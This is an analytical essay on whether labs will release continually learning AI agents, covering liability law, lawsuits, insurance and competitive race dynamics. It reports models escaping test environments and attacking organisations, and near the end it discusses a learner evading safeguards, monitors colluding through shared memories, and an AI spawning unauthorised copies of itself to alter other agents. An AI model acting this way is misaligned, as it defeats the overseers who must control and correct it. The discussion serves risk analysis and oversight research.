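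The law can treat a product as new if it changes enough. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is "substantial" if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or otherwise changes or increases the risk. According to the recitals, continuous learning can cause such a modification, and the product then counts as reaching the market again when the change happens. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, so this would restart that period. It could also bring older agents under the new rules. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Jones Day, makes a similar point about updates in general.

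A lab might avoid this restart if its risk assessment had already covered the change. It would still be liable for the defect, because the rule about software within its control applies whether or not the modification was substantial.

In the insurance example, the software company could also count as a manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it, takes on a manufacturer's liability. But a manufacturer keeps control over modifications it authorises or consents to. If the software company retrained the model with the lab's permission, an injured person could probably seek compensation from both.

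### Proving the case against a changing agent

The family still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. It has never seen the agent's weights and couldn't interpret them, so the directive makes proof easier in several ways.

If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the lab to disclose relevant evidence. If the lab refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the loss. The recitals include an example of this difficulty, which is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The lab can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

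These rules leave a gap when an agent changes every night. The lab has to disclose only the evidence it has, and it may not have kept the version that deleted the photographs. The recitals partly fill the gap by presuming a product defective if it lacks record-keeping that another law requires. A lab that kept no old versions would also find it harder to rebut the family's account.

One of the lab's few remaining defences is to prove that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. For a learning agent, this covers knowledge from the whole period in which the lab controlled it, so a test invented a year after release would count if the lab still controlled the agent then. Member states may refuse to allow this defence for some products.

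The lab can ask the court to reduce the award if the family's own negligence, such as ignoring a safety update, contributed to the loss. A third party's actions don't reduce the award, so the lab would still owe the family the full amount if an attacker had used a series of innocent-looking messages to teach the agent to delete files. The lab also can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person.

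### Losses that the directive leaves out

These rules are severe for a lab, but they cover a narrow set of losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. The garden centre chain could not use the directive to recover the cost of its supplier records. Wilf-Townsend's insurance clients could not use it either, because, according to the recitals, discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves.

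Those claims depend on contracts, data protection law, discrimination law and each country's general law of negligence. The EU planned a second directive to make AI claims easier under national fault rules. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

This limits the directive's effect on the product the LessWrong commenters had in mind. An agent sold as a remote worker for $10,000 a month would mostly work for companies, and most of the damage it did would be to them. The directive would matter if the agent's mistake injured a person, for example by corrupting a hospital's medication records.

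National governments are also behind schedule. Jones Day found that only Hungary had adopted the necessary law by June 2026, although ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October that software and AI should count as products there too. Its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

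### American law looks at the day of sale

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts usually ask whether a product was defective when it was sold. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also judges defects at the time of "sale or distribution". This test works well for a ladder, which changes little after it is sold. But an agent that was safe when sold in January and had learned dangerous behavior by June might not count as defective.

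A claimant could try to get around this by arguing that the agent's design was already defective in January because it allowed dangerous learning. In many states the claimant would have to show that the lab could have used a reasonable alternative design, and could point to a tested snapshot with editable notes. The more widely labs adopt such methods, the harder it becomes for any one lab to defend releasing an agent without them. The lab would answer that the safer design was much less useful, so a jury could end up deciding how much the limits reduced the agent's abilities.

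The claimant could also argue that every update was a new distribution. That argument fits Cursor fairly well, since it tests and releases distinct versions of Composer, but is less natural for an agent whose weights shift a little after every conversation. A negligence claim avoids the problem, because a lab can be careless after a sale by failing to monitor an agent or warn its users.

American courts also haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, so it can't be a defective one, and that a chatbot isn't liable for criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

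The second argument would be weaker for an agent, because an agent can do damage directly, such as by deleting a ledger, whereas a chatbot gives people words that they may or may not act on. The EU's recitals make a related distinction by treating software as a product but excluding mere information, such as the content of an e-book.

### The chatbot injury suits

The largest test of these theories so far involves ordinary chatbots. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from around California (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information about harming themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*,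 2026).

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 more complaints on October 13 and 14 alone. Four came from individuals in San Francisco, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. The other eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The state claims closely resemble ones that Meta settled in August.

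Plaintiffs can bring several ordinary legal claims over the same facts. The claims in three of the San Francisco complaints include product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and wrongful death, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

On December 1, the families suing OpenAI were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. But in April OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

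None of these suits concerns an agent that rewrote its own weights, but some of the same disputes would arise if one did. In one of the coordinated cases, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin links his mental illness and suicide to a new version of ChatGPT, alleging that the harm came after the upgrade to GPT-4o. A jury can compare those two named versions, but with a continual learner, the lawyers might have to find the harmful change among hundreds of small ones.

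OpenAI has also blamed a user, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. In its defence against his parents, it said that his "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A lab could make this argument more forcefully about a learning agent, because the user would have helped to train it. But the lab would struggle to call that training unforeseeable after advertising an agent that learns from its users.

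The parents of Wan Bowen, who had epilepsy, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication. She died around February 12, 2026, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT the next day. OpenAI responded to the suit partly by saying that this older model is no longer available, City News Service reported in *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. Her chat history survived, and OpenAI can presumably still examine the model, but if she had used a learning agent that overwrote itself every night, the version she talked to might no longer exist.

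Outsiders already struggle to tell which version they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documents of 13 companies that develop or host models. None gave enough information to link a published safety test to the system people use. A court can order a company to reveal more, but a claimant may need some of that information to decide whether to sue.

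### Lawsuits over agents that were never released

A lab can become liable before it sells anything. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI has faced heavier legal consequences so far.

On August 4 a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) accuses the company of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the group said OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws and told it to stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. Alabama issued a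 subpoena later that month.

The eight state suits in October also cited the intrusions. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas asked the court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* also reports that OpenAI says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company adds that every major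 lab has this problem. No court has tested California's allegations.

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. It exempts research, and some lawyers think it doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

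The disclosures don't suggest that continual learning caused the intrusions. The intrusions matter here because a lab that kept a learner in-house and sold only tested snapshots could still be liable for this kind of harm. Hugging Face was not using the experimental models as a customer, so OpenAI had no terms of service to limit what it might owe for the intrusions.

### What one shared fault could cost

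To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lab rents one learning agent to each of 10,000 customers for $10,000 a month. Each agent brings in $120,000 a year, for a total of $1.2 billion.

In an ordinary year, ten agents make unrelated mistakes that cost their customers $1 million each. The lab pays $10 million, or less than 1% of its revenue. It could cover this by adding $1,000 to each customer's annual bill.

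Now suppose the agents share what they learn, and one faulty update causes the same $1 million loss at each of 20% of customers (2,000 in all). The losses would total $2 billion, or 20 months of revenue.

Contracts and problems of proof could greatly reduce what the seller pays. Business software contracts often limit the seller's liability to about a year's fees, which would be $120,000 per customer in this example. Some customers may also be unable to prove that the update caused their loss. The table shows the effect if only one in ten can.

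| What happens | The lab pays | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated mistakes | $10 million | 0.8% |
| Shared fault, every loss paid in full | $2 billion | 167% |
| Shared fault, payments limited to a year's fees | $240 million | 20% |
| Shared fault, one customer in ten proves the cause | $200 million | 17% |
| Shared fault, with both reductions | $24 million | 2% |

With both reductions, even a disaster for 2,000 customers would cost the lab little more than a week's revenue. The customers would bear nearly 99% of the loss.

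But the last two rows probably understate the lab's liability. A customer with an isolated loss may struggle to show that the agent caused it, but 2,000 customers who suffer the same loss in the week after the same update have much better evidence. In Europe, a court may be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Copies that share an update look more like a series than copies that have each learned separately. A contract's liability limits also don't bind people who never signed it, such as a customer's own clients.

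The frequency of shared faults matters as much as their size. If the lab pays in full, a shared fault with a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident costs it $10 million a year on average, the same as the ten unrelated mistakes. If the lab would otherwise make a profit of $600 million a year, the chance would have to reach 30% before the average cost cancelled out the profit. A lab that cared only about averages might therefore release an agent with a 10% chance of such an accident every year. A more cautious lab would also consider that a single accident would take more than three years of profit.

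A lab could reduce the risk fairly cheaply by first sending each update to 1% of its customers. The same fault would then affect about 20 of them and cost $20 million, if it appeared during the trial. This gives labs a strong financial reason to stage releases, but a weaker one to give up shared learning. In *era of continual learning*, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that labs may even subsidise customers who let a model train on their work, which would encourage shared learning.

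### Insurers have begun to exclude AI

Insurance works best when claims are unrelated, because premiums from the many customers without losses pay for the few who have them. This fails when a fault reaches 2,000 businesses at once, because too many customers have losses at the same time.

Some insurers began excluding AI-related claims before anyone sold a general-purpose agent that rewrites its own weights. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, to be added to several kinds of management and professional policy. Insurers choose whether to add such exclusions, so we can't infer from the wording alone how many businesses have lost cover. The new EU directive requires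 the European Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, but not until December 2030.

Exclusions could affect even labs that insure themselves. A business that can't insure against an agent's mistakes may refuse to use the agent, or demand that the lab promise to cover any losses the agent causes the business. A large customer could probably get such a promise, but the garden centre chain would more likely have to accept the lab's standard terms.

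### Whether the bill would deter a lab

Liability could cost labs enough to affect how they release learning agents, but it gives them only a modest reason not to release them at all. An agent doing paid remote work would most likely cause business losses, which are the losses a lab can most easily limit by contract. The strictest law, the EU directive, protects consumers and does not cover most business losses.

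Slow litigation weakens the deterrent further. The Raine family sued in 2025, and lawyers were still arguing over liability for ChatGPT at the end of 2026. If the lab in the illustration fought a $2 billion claim for three years while its agents stayed on the market, it would take in $3.6 billion before it had to pay. A smaller lab with $500 million in assets could lose no more than that, so the other $1.5 billion of the claim would not affect its decision.

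Lawsuits, including claims over deaths, did not stop OpenAI from launching agents. It began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, around October 1, 2026, when at least a dozen injury suits and Florida's case were already pending. The company may have expected to win, or it may have thought the product was worth releasing even if it lost.

Liability could also push a lab towards a less safe design. The EU directive imposes the most liability on manufacturers that keep control of their products. A lab might try to avoid this liability by selling an agent that learns on the customer's computer and that the lab cannot update. It could then argue that any defect arose after the agent left its control. The family with the missing photographs could reply that the ability to learn dangerous behaviour was a defect from the start, and the directive's recitals would support them.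 But if the lab won, it would have reduced its liability by giving up the ability to repair the agent.

For now, few labs would want to give customers the weights of their best models, since customers could copy them. As long as labs run these agents on their own servers, they will find it hard to argue that someone else was in control. A court order to stop testing, which Arkansas has requested, could deter labs more than damages would, because they can budget for damages but can't sell an agent that they aren't allowed to finish.

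## The case that commercial pressure will force release

Liability would add to the cost of selling a learning agent, but the income could be much larger. If a lab believed that a rival was about to collect that income, it might release its own agent before it felt ready.

### What learning adds to an agent's value

Employers would pay far more for an agent that kept what it learned than for one with no memory, because it could do work that now needs an experienced person. A new bookkeeper earns a full salary while she finds out where the old invoices are and which suppliers always bill late. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel mentions the common view that employees are not worth their pay until they have been in a job for six months or more. An agent with no memory remains as inexperienced as a new hire, however long it is used.

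Learning could also make an agent cheaper to run. The start-up Engram's launch announcement (2026) gives the example of a 70,000-word contract, which takes up about 400 kilobytes as text, while the working memory a model builds when reading it can exceed 100 gigabytes. A model that keeps nothing has to rebuild that memory every time someone asks about the contract. Engram instead trains a compact memory of a company's documents once and reuses it.

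Engram says its models match or beat leading ones while using up to 100 times fewer tokens. Simon Last, a co-founder of Notion, a software company that is testing them, reports nearly the quality of leading models with about ten times fewer tokens. A tenfold reduction would cut a $30,000 monthly token bill to $3,000, not counting the cost of training the memory.

### Why customers would find it hard to leave

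Suppose a learning agent has kept a company's accounts for two years at $10,000 a month. A rival lab offers an equally capable agent for $8,000, but it would be worth only half as much for the first six months, while it learned the business. Switching would cost the company $30,000 in lost work, which would take 15 months of savings to recover. The first lab could therefore charge more than its rival and still keep the customer.

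This advantage depends on where the agent stores what it has learned. Memories stored as text are easy to move. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an agent's memories as files that customers can export. In October 2025, Claude gained an experimental feature for importing memories from rival assistants, although users had to copy them by hand or upload a file (CHIP, *Claude zyskuje zdolność zapamiętywania i dogania konkurencję*, 2025).

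Learned weights are much harder to move than notes. An adapter trained for one model is useless with another. If the lab also keeps the main model on its own servers, the customer can't take the trained agent anywhere. A lab that wants to keep its customers therefore has a commercial reason to prefer weight-based learning, even though notes are easier to inspect and correct.

Some start-ups sell their products as a way to avoid this trap. Engram says its customers own their memories and no model provider can extract them. But an adapter is only useful to a customer who can also run the model it was made for. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's chief executive, Dan Biderman, says the company needs direct access to a model's weights and finds this easiest with open models. The big labs don't give that access to their best models.

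### The data that labs discard

Patel argues that labs are throwing away their most valuable data. When a company uses a model, its requests reveal how the company works, what it needs and which mistakes the model tends to make. A lab cannot learn most of this before release.

Labs are betting that they can do without continual learning because skills learned on replayable tasks will carry over to everything else. Patel doubts this because agents that operate ordinary websites and programs have improved slowly. Such agents should be well suited to training, since it is easy to check whether one has ordered the right item. But a lab can't send a thousand agents to practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Labs have to build imitations of common sites and programs instead, which takes a lot of work, and running a company would be much harder to imitate.

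If Patel is right, a lab that delays release loses experience as well as sales. A rival that deployed 10,000 learning agents a year earlier would have 10,000 more agent-years of experience. That experience would make its agents better, which would attract more customers and produce still more experience.

Patel admits that how far the labs' current training will generalise is an open question. If it generalised well, labs would have less incentive to release continual learning agents. They could also capture most of the data by training the next model on records of a frozen model's work, but customers would benefit from the lessons later, and a competitor could exploit the delay.

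### The labs' need for growth

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

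OpenAI has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the last quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Investors have become more careful. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (The Business Times, *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*).

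A learning agent could change these figures substantially. OpenAI's shortfall implies that it had forecast about $62 billion. At the LessWrong commenter's price of $10,000 a month, 100,000 agents would bring in the missing $12 billion a year.

The company hopes to list its shares in 2027, so it has a reason to show growth soon. Anthropic listed in November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest public offering ever. Its shares fell below their listing price, then rose to 45% above it by early December. Managers at both companies now have to think about how investors would react if they held back a product and a competitor launched a similar one.

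None of this reporting connects OpenAI's plateau with continual learning. The company says it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, and it is looking to advertising and cybersecurity for new income. Anthropic has also raised enormous sums while selling frozen models. The financial pressure is therefore greatest on a lab that has fallen behind and needs something its competitor doesn't have.

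### Who already builds systems that learn

Datawizz, like Cursor, retrains models on their users' behaviour. In January 2026 it launched a service that does this for companies that use small, specialised models (Datawizz, 2026). If a support worker edits the model's suggested reply, the service turns the edit into a training example. If a customer reopens a complaint, the service counts the earlier answer as a failure. It tests each update against recent requests before rolling it out.

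Engram, which announced $98 million in funding in June, wants to go further. It trains adapters for each team, and its founders told Sequoia Capital that they imagine everyone having a model that is always training. They compare the intended result to an employee who has been at the company for years. This is still a goal, and the launch announcement describes tests with Microsoft and Notion and a partnership with Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, but no general release. One of Engram's founders created Cartridges, which had mixed results in the comparison by Harrington and colleagues, but Engram also uses several other methods.

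Noeri, founded by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, announced $110 million in funding on November 16. Its system studies a company's data and work, then changes the instructions, the tools, the model used for each step and, "where it pays off", the weights. It explains every change and sends it to a person for approval. Safety researchers want this kind of control, though it works better for instructions than for weights. Noeri is working with selected partners, some of them also investors.

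Google has published research on a more ambitious design. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) describes a model that alternates between taking in information and processing it offline. The method builds on an idea that *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented as a way to reduce catastrophic forgetting. Some parts of the model update quickly and hold recent information, while others update slowly and hold lasting knowledge.

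During "sleep", the model activates spare weights in a slower part and trains them to reproduce what a faster part has learned. The new knowledge gets its own weights, so it is less likely to overwrite the old. In the next phase, "dreaming", the model generates practice material and trains on it without humans supervising individual examples.

Google described the work in a post on October 27, 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the researchers tested the method on open Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. One model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another and lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones. The new facts in the experiments came from documents, not from users' conversations. Google did not report how much computing a period of sleep takes, and it announced no plans to put the method into a product.

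Anthropic also offers a feature called dreaming, but it only edits notes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its launch on May 6. A developer gives Claude an existing memory and records of up to 100 past sessions, and Claude writes a new version that merges duplicates and replaces outdated entries. Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, says the original memory stays intact, so the developer can compare the two versions and discard the new one. Developers can also let dreaming update memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

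The announcement reports that Harvey's agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in the company's own tests. Anthropic published further results on November 6. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* reports that Claude organised 350,000 company documents over 128 dreaming sessions, and that its accuracy on 25 difficult questions rose from 13% to 48%. The process used a lot of computing power. TecnoAndroid's *Claude e il dreaming* confirms that the model's weights did not change. If notes can produce gains this large, labs may have less reason to risk changing weights.

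| System | What changes | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | All the weights of a coding model | On sale, with tests before each release |
| Datawizz | Weights of specialised models | Launched, with tests before each rollout |
| Engram | Small added sets of weights for each team | Partners testing it |
| Noeri | Instructions, tools and sometimes weights | Work with selected partners |
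| Google's sleep method | Weights inside the model | Research on small open models |
| Anthropic's dreaming | Notes only | Research preview |

By early December 2026, no frontier lab had announced a general-purpose model that updates its weights from everyday use. Wilf-Townsend had found none a year earlier, and Noeri's announcement still describes today's models as frozen after training. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the labs are holding such a model back or don't have one that works well enough to sell.

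### How release could happen in small steps

A lab may never face a clear choice about whether to release a learning agent. Suppose it releases a new version of its model every 90 days and keeps halving the interval because customers like newer models. After four halvings, a new version comes out every five or six days. If a thorough test takes a week, the lab must test more than one version at a time or test each one less. After nine halvings, the interval is about four hours. Each halving looks like a modest improvement to the release schedule rather than a decision to release a continual learner.

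A company might also begin by having someone review every change to an agent's memory. After 500 changes without a problem, the review would seem like a waste of time, and the company could switch to automatic updates. Anthropic already offers both review and automatic updates for notes, and Datawizz lets customers decide how continuously their models train. A lab that offered a similar setting for a powerful agent could leave thousands of customers to decide separately, each with its own deadlines in mind.

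Some designs would also remove the point at which people now expect a release decision. Behrouz and colleagues write that a continual learner has no clear boundary between training and testing, only periods when it receives information and periods when it processes what it has. Search Engine Journal points out that if Google used the sleep method in a product, the model's knowledge could change between named versions without an announcement. That prediction is based on the design, and Google could choose to announce each update.

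Products that keep learning may also change how labs organise their work. Jessy Lin, another founder of Engram, told Sequoia Capital that researchers at the big labs currently finish a model and hand it to a product team. When a model is always training, customers' use of the product determines what it learns, so Lin thinks research and product work must become much more closely connected. That would probably improve the product, but it could also remove the handover, which is a convenient point for someone to say that a model isn't ready.

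A limit on drift with a fixed reference point could prevent this kind of gradual release, if the lab set it in advance.

### A model of two labs in a race

Even labs that want to be careful may cut precautions if they fear losing to a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out when this happens in a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. The same reasoning can apply to a race to release a learning agent.

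Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between zero and a maximum *μ*. The team chooses a safety level *s* from zero (no precautions) to one (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Every team values its own success at one and a disaster at zero. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. If *e* is zero, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is one, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

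Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other lab can win by choosing a level just below 0.4, which gives it an expected value of almost 0.4. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The other lab therefore has a reason to race, and the leader has to reduce its precautions to stay ahead.

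This continues until the second lab gains nothing by racing. If the leader's safety level is *s* and its lead is *Δ*, that point comes when

*s* − *Δ* = *s*(1 − *e*)

so *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of one. In this example the leader ends up at 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. It wins the race but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A leader whose lead was at least as large as the enmity could take every precaution and still win.

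Lock-in would make such a race more dangerous. If customers could switch freely, a lab would lose little by coming second, and enmity might be only 0.25. A lab leading by 0.2 could then keep its safety level at 0.8. If the winner's agents learned each customer's business and none could practically leave, enmity might rise to 0.5, and the leading lab's safety level would fall to 0.4.

The number of teams and what they know also affect the risk. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is one and enmity is 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

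| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts, and small changes in the assumptions can alter them a lot. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, changes the zero in the table to 17%. But in every version of the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because nobody knows that a competitor is close behind. However, secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another and agree to slow down.

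The model leaves out much of what might restrain a real lab. It assumes a single winner, although several labs can sell agents at once. It omits courts, regulators and customers who avoid unreliable products. It also assumes that every precaution slows a lab down, but some, such as fixing a faulty reward, make an agent more useful. Finally, it assumes a disaster would hurt everyone equally, but an agent that ruined a customer's records would harm its maker's reputation and might help a competitor.

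The result is still useful because nobody in the model is reckless. Each team prefers a safe AI to a disaster and cuts precautions only because of what it expects the other to do. So a manager's sincere promise to be careful is weak evidence about what a lab will do when its lead is small and it would lose a lot by coming second.

### Pressure from open-weight models

A closed lab can decide not to let its model learn after release, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce that choice, because anyone can download the weights and change them. Methods for doing so are already public. Google's researchers tested theirs on open models, and start-ups such as Engram find open models the easiest to work with.

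Subramani and colleagues suggest in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that open learners could push closed labs to drop their limits, but this depends on how much more capable the open learners are. Suppose a closed, frozen model can do 75% of a company's tasks and an open learner starts at 60%. If the learner gains two percentage points a month on the job and new versions of the closed model gain one, the learner catches up after 15 months. But if the closed model also gains two points a month, the learner never catches up, and the lab has no need to copy it.

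Biderman's estimate suggests a fairly small advantage. He told Sequoia Capital that there will consistently be specialised tasks that general models can't yet do well but will learn to do three to six months later. A customised learner could be worth paying for during that time. That might be enough to win customers in fields where every firm works differently, but it would not make frozen models obsolete.

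Closed labs could also respond with a bounded learner of their own. Subramani and colleagues think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable. They think labs might keep such agents mostly in-house and give only a few trusted partners access for difficult research. But they make that prediction assuming that open-source developers put no competitive pressure on the labs.

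## The case that labs can hold back

A lab that built a working continual learner could profit from it without selling it. It could use the learner for its own research and sell customers a model that is easier to control. The lab would have selfish reasons to do this, so the argument doesn't depend on its good intentions. However, some of those reasons would weaken as the technology improved.

### Why a lab might keep its learner

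After six months in a lab's research department, a learner would have picked up which experiments had failed, how the next model would work and perhaps where the lab's security was weakest. If the lab then sold access to it, a competitor could subscribe and ask for this information. Training the learner to refuse such questions might not help for long, since continual learning can gradually undo that training. The second LessWrong commenter thought accumulated secrets could make even a frozen snapshot too risky to share. The lab could instead train and sell a second learner with no access to confidential work, but it would lack much of what the first had learned.

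Customers also have secrets. A law firm would not want a shared learner to carry its strategy to the firm on the other side of a case, so it might insist on its own learner. That could be expensive. A frozen model is cheap to run partly because many customers share one set of weights on the same machines. If a large model occupies eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each, running it around the clock costs about $17,500 a month, or $175 each for 100 customers. A customer with completely separate weights would have to pay the whole $17,500 before training costs, well above the LessWrong commenter's price of $10,000. But small adapters on a shared model would avoid most of this expense, and if computing costs halved within a year, even a separate copy would cost less than $9,000 a month to run.

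Paying experts to maintain the learners would add to the cost. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month and can maintain five learners, each learner costs another $4,000 a month, and 10,000 learners need 2,000 engineers. The LessWrong commenters expected a good enough learner to maintain itself. That would remove this obstacle, but also the people most likely to notice that something had gone wrong.

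A learner might be worth more to a lab as a researcher than as a product. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 1,000 learners. Renting them out at $10,000 a month each would bring in $120 million a year. If a year of using them for research instead let the lab release its next model a month early, and that model earned an extra $500 million a month, the lab would make more than four times as much. This is a good reason to delay sales while chips are scarce, but a weaker one for a lab that needs the rental income to buy more chips.

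Many business buyers also want a product that behaves the same way each month. OpenAI and Anthropic already let software developers choose a dated version of a model, so that an update doesn't unexpectedly break their products. An insurer that spent two weeks checking each new version against old claims could manage two versions a year, but monthly versions would take 24 weeks a year to check, and it couldn't keep up with daily ones. Cursor's customers accept a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, perhaps because programmers quickly notice when code doesn't run. An insurer might not notice an unfair decision for years, so it would probably prefer a fixed model that keeps notes on its business. That would give it some of the benefits of learning without a new model to check.

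### Moving the risk inside

These incentives support the prediction by Subramani and colleagues in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that labs will mostly keep unbounded learners in-house and sell tested snapshots. The prediction assumes that labs face no competition from open-source learners and that regulators won't press them to avoid a large gap between the systems they use internally and those they sell. Pressure from regulators could backfire if a lab closed the gap by releasing its learner. Subramani and colleagues are unsure whether the danger from continual learning will come mainly from internal or public use.

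Keeping a continually learning agent inside the lab would protect the public from many ordinary mistakes and prevent most attackers from teaching it. But the lab's own staff would still have to use it before it has been tested. If customers' snapshots are one to three weeks behind the agent, staff are working with one to three weeks of untested learning.

They would also be giving the learner unusually sensitive work. An in-house learner might write the code that trains its successors or maintain the systems that monitor it. Subramani and colleagues warn that a learner that can read about the latest safeguards is more likely to learn how to get around them. Using another AI as a monitor also becomes harder. A monitor that can't read the learner's memories has less information than the system it is checking, but if it shares those memories, the two could use them as a hidden channel to cooperate.

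Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with mostly benign motives at release could become dangerous during internal use. A rare tendency to seek power might appear only when the AI has an ambitious task and a lot of computing power, so tests before deployment would miss it. An affected copy could then influence others through shared code. It might also start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company and use that copy to alter other agents' memory files, standing instructions or the servers they run on.

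Redwood Research cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an existing example of a trait spreading during use. That behavior was crude and public, but an AI that wanted to gain influence would have to hide its efforts. Redwood thinks current models are unlikely to do this because they are unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. It still considers spread during use the most plausible near-term way for an AI to start consistently working against its developer.

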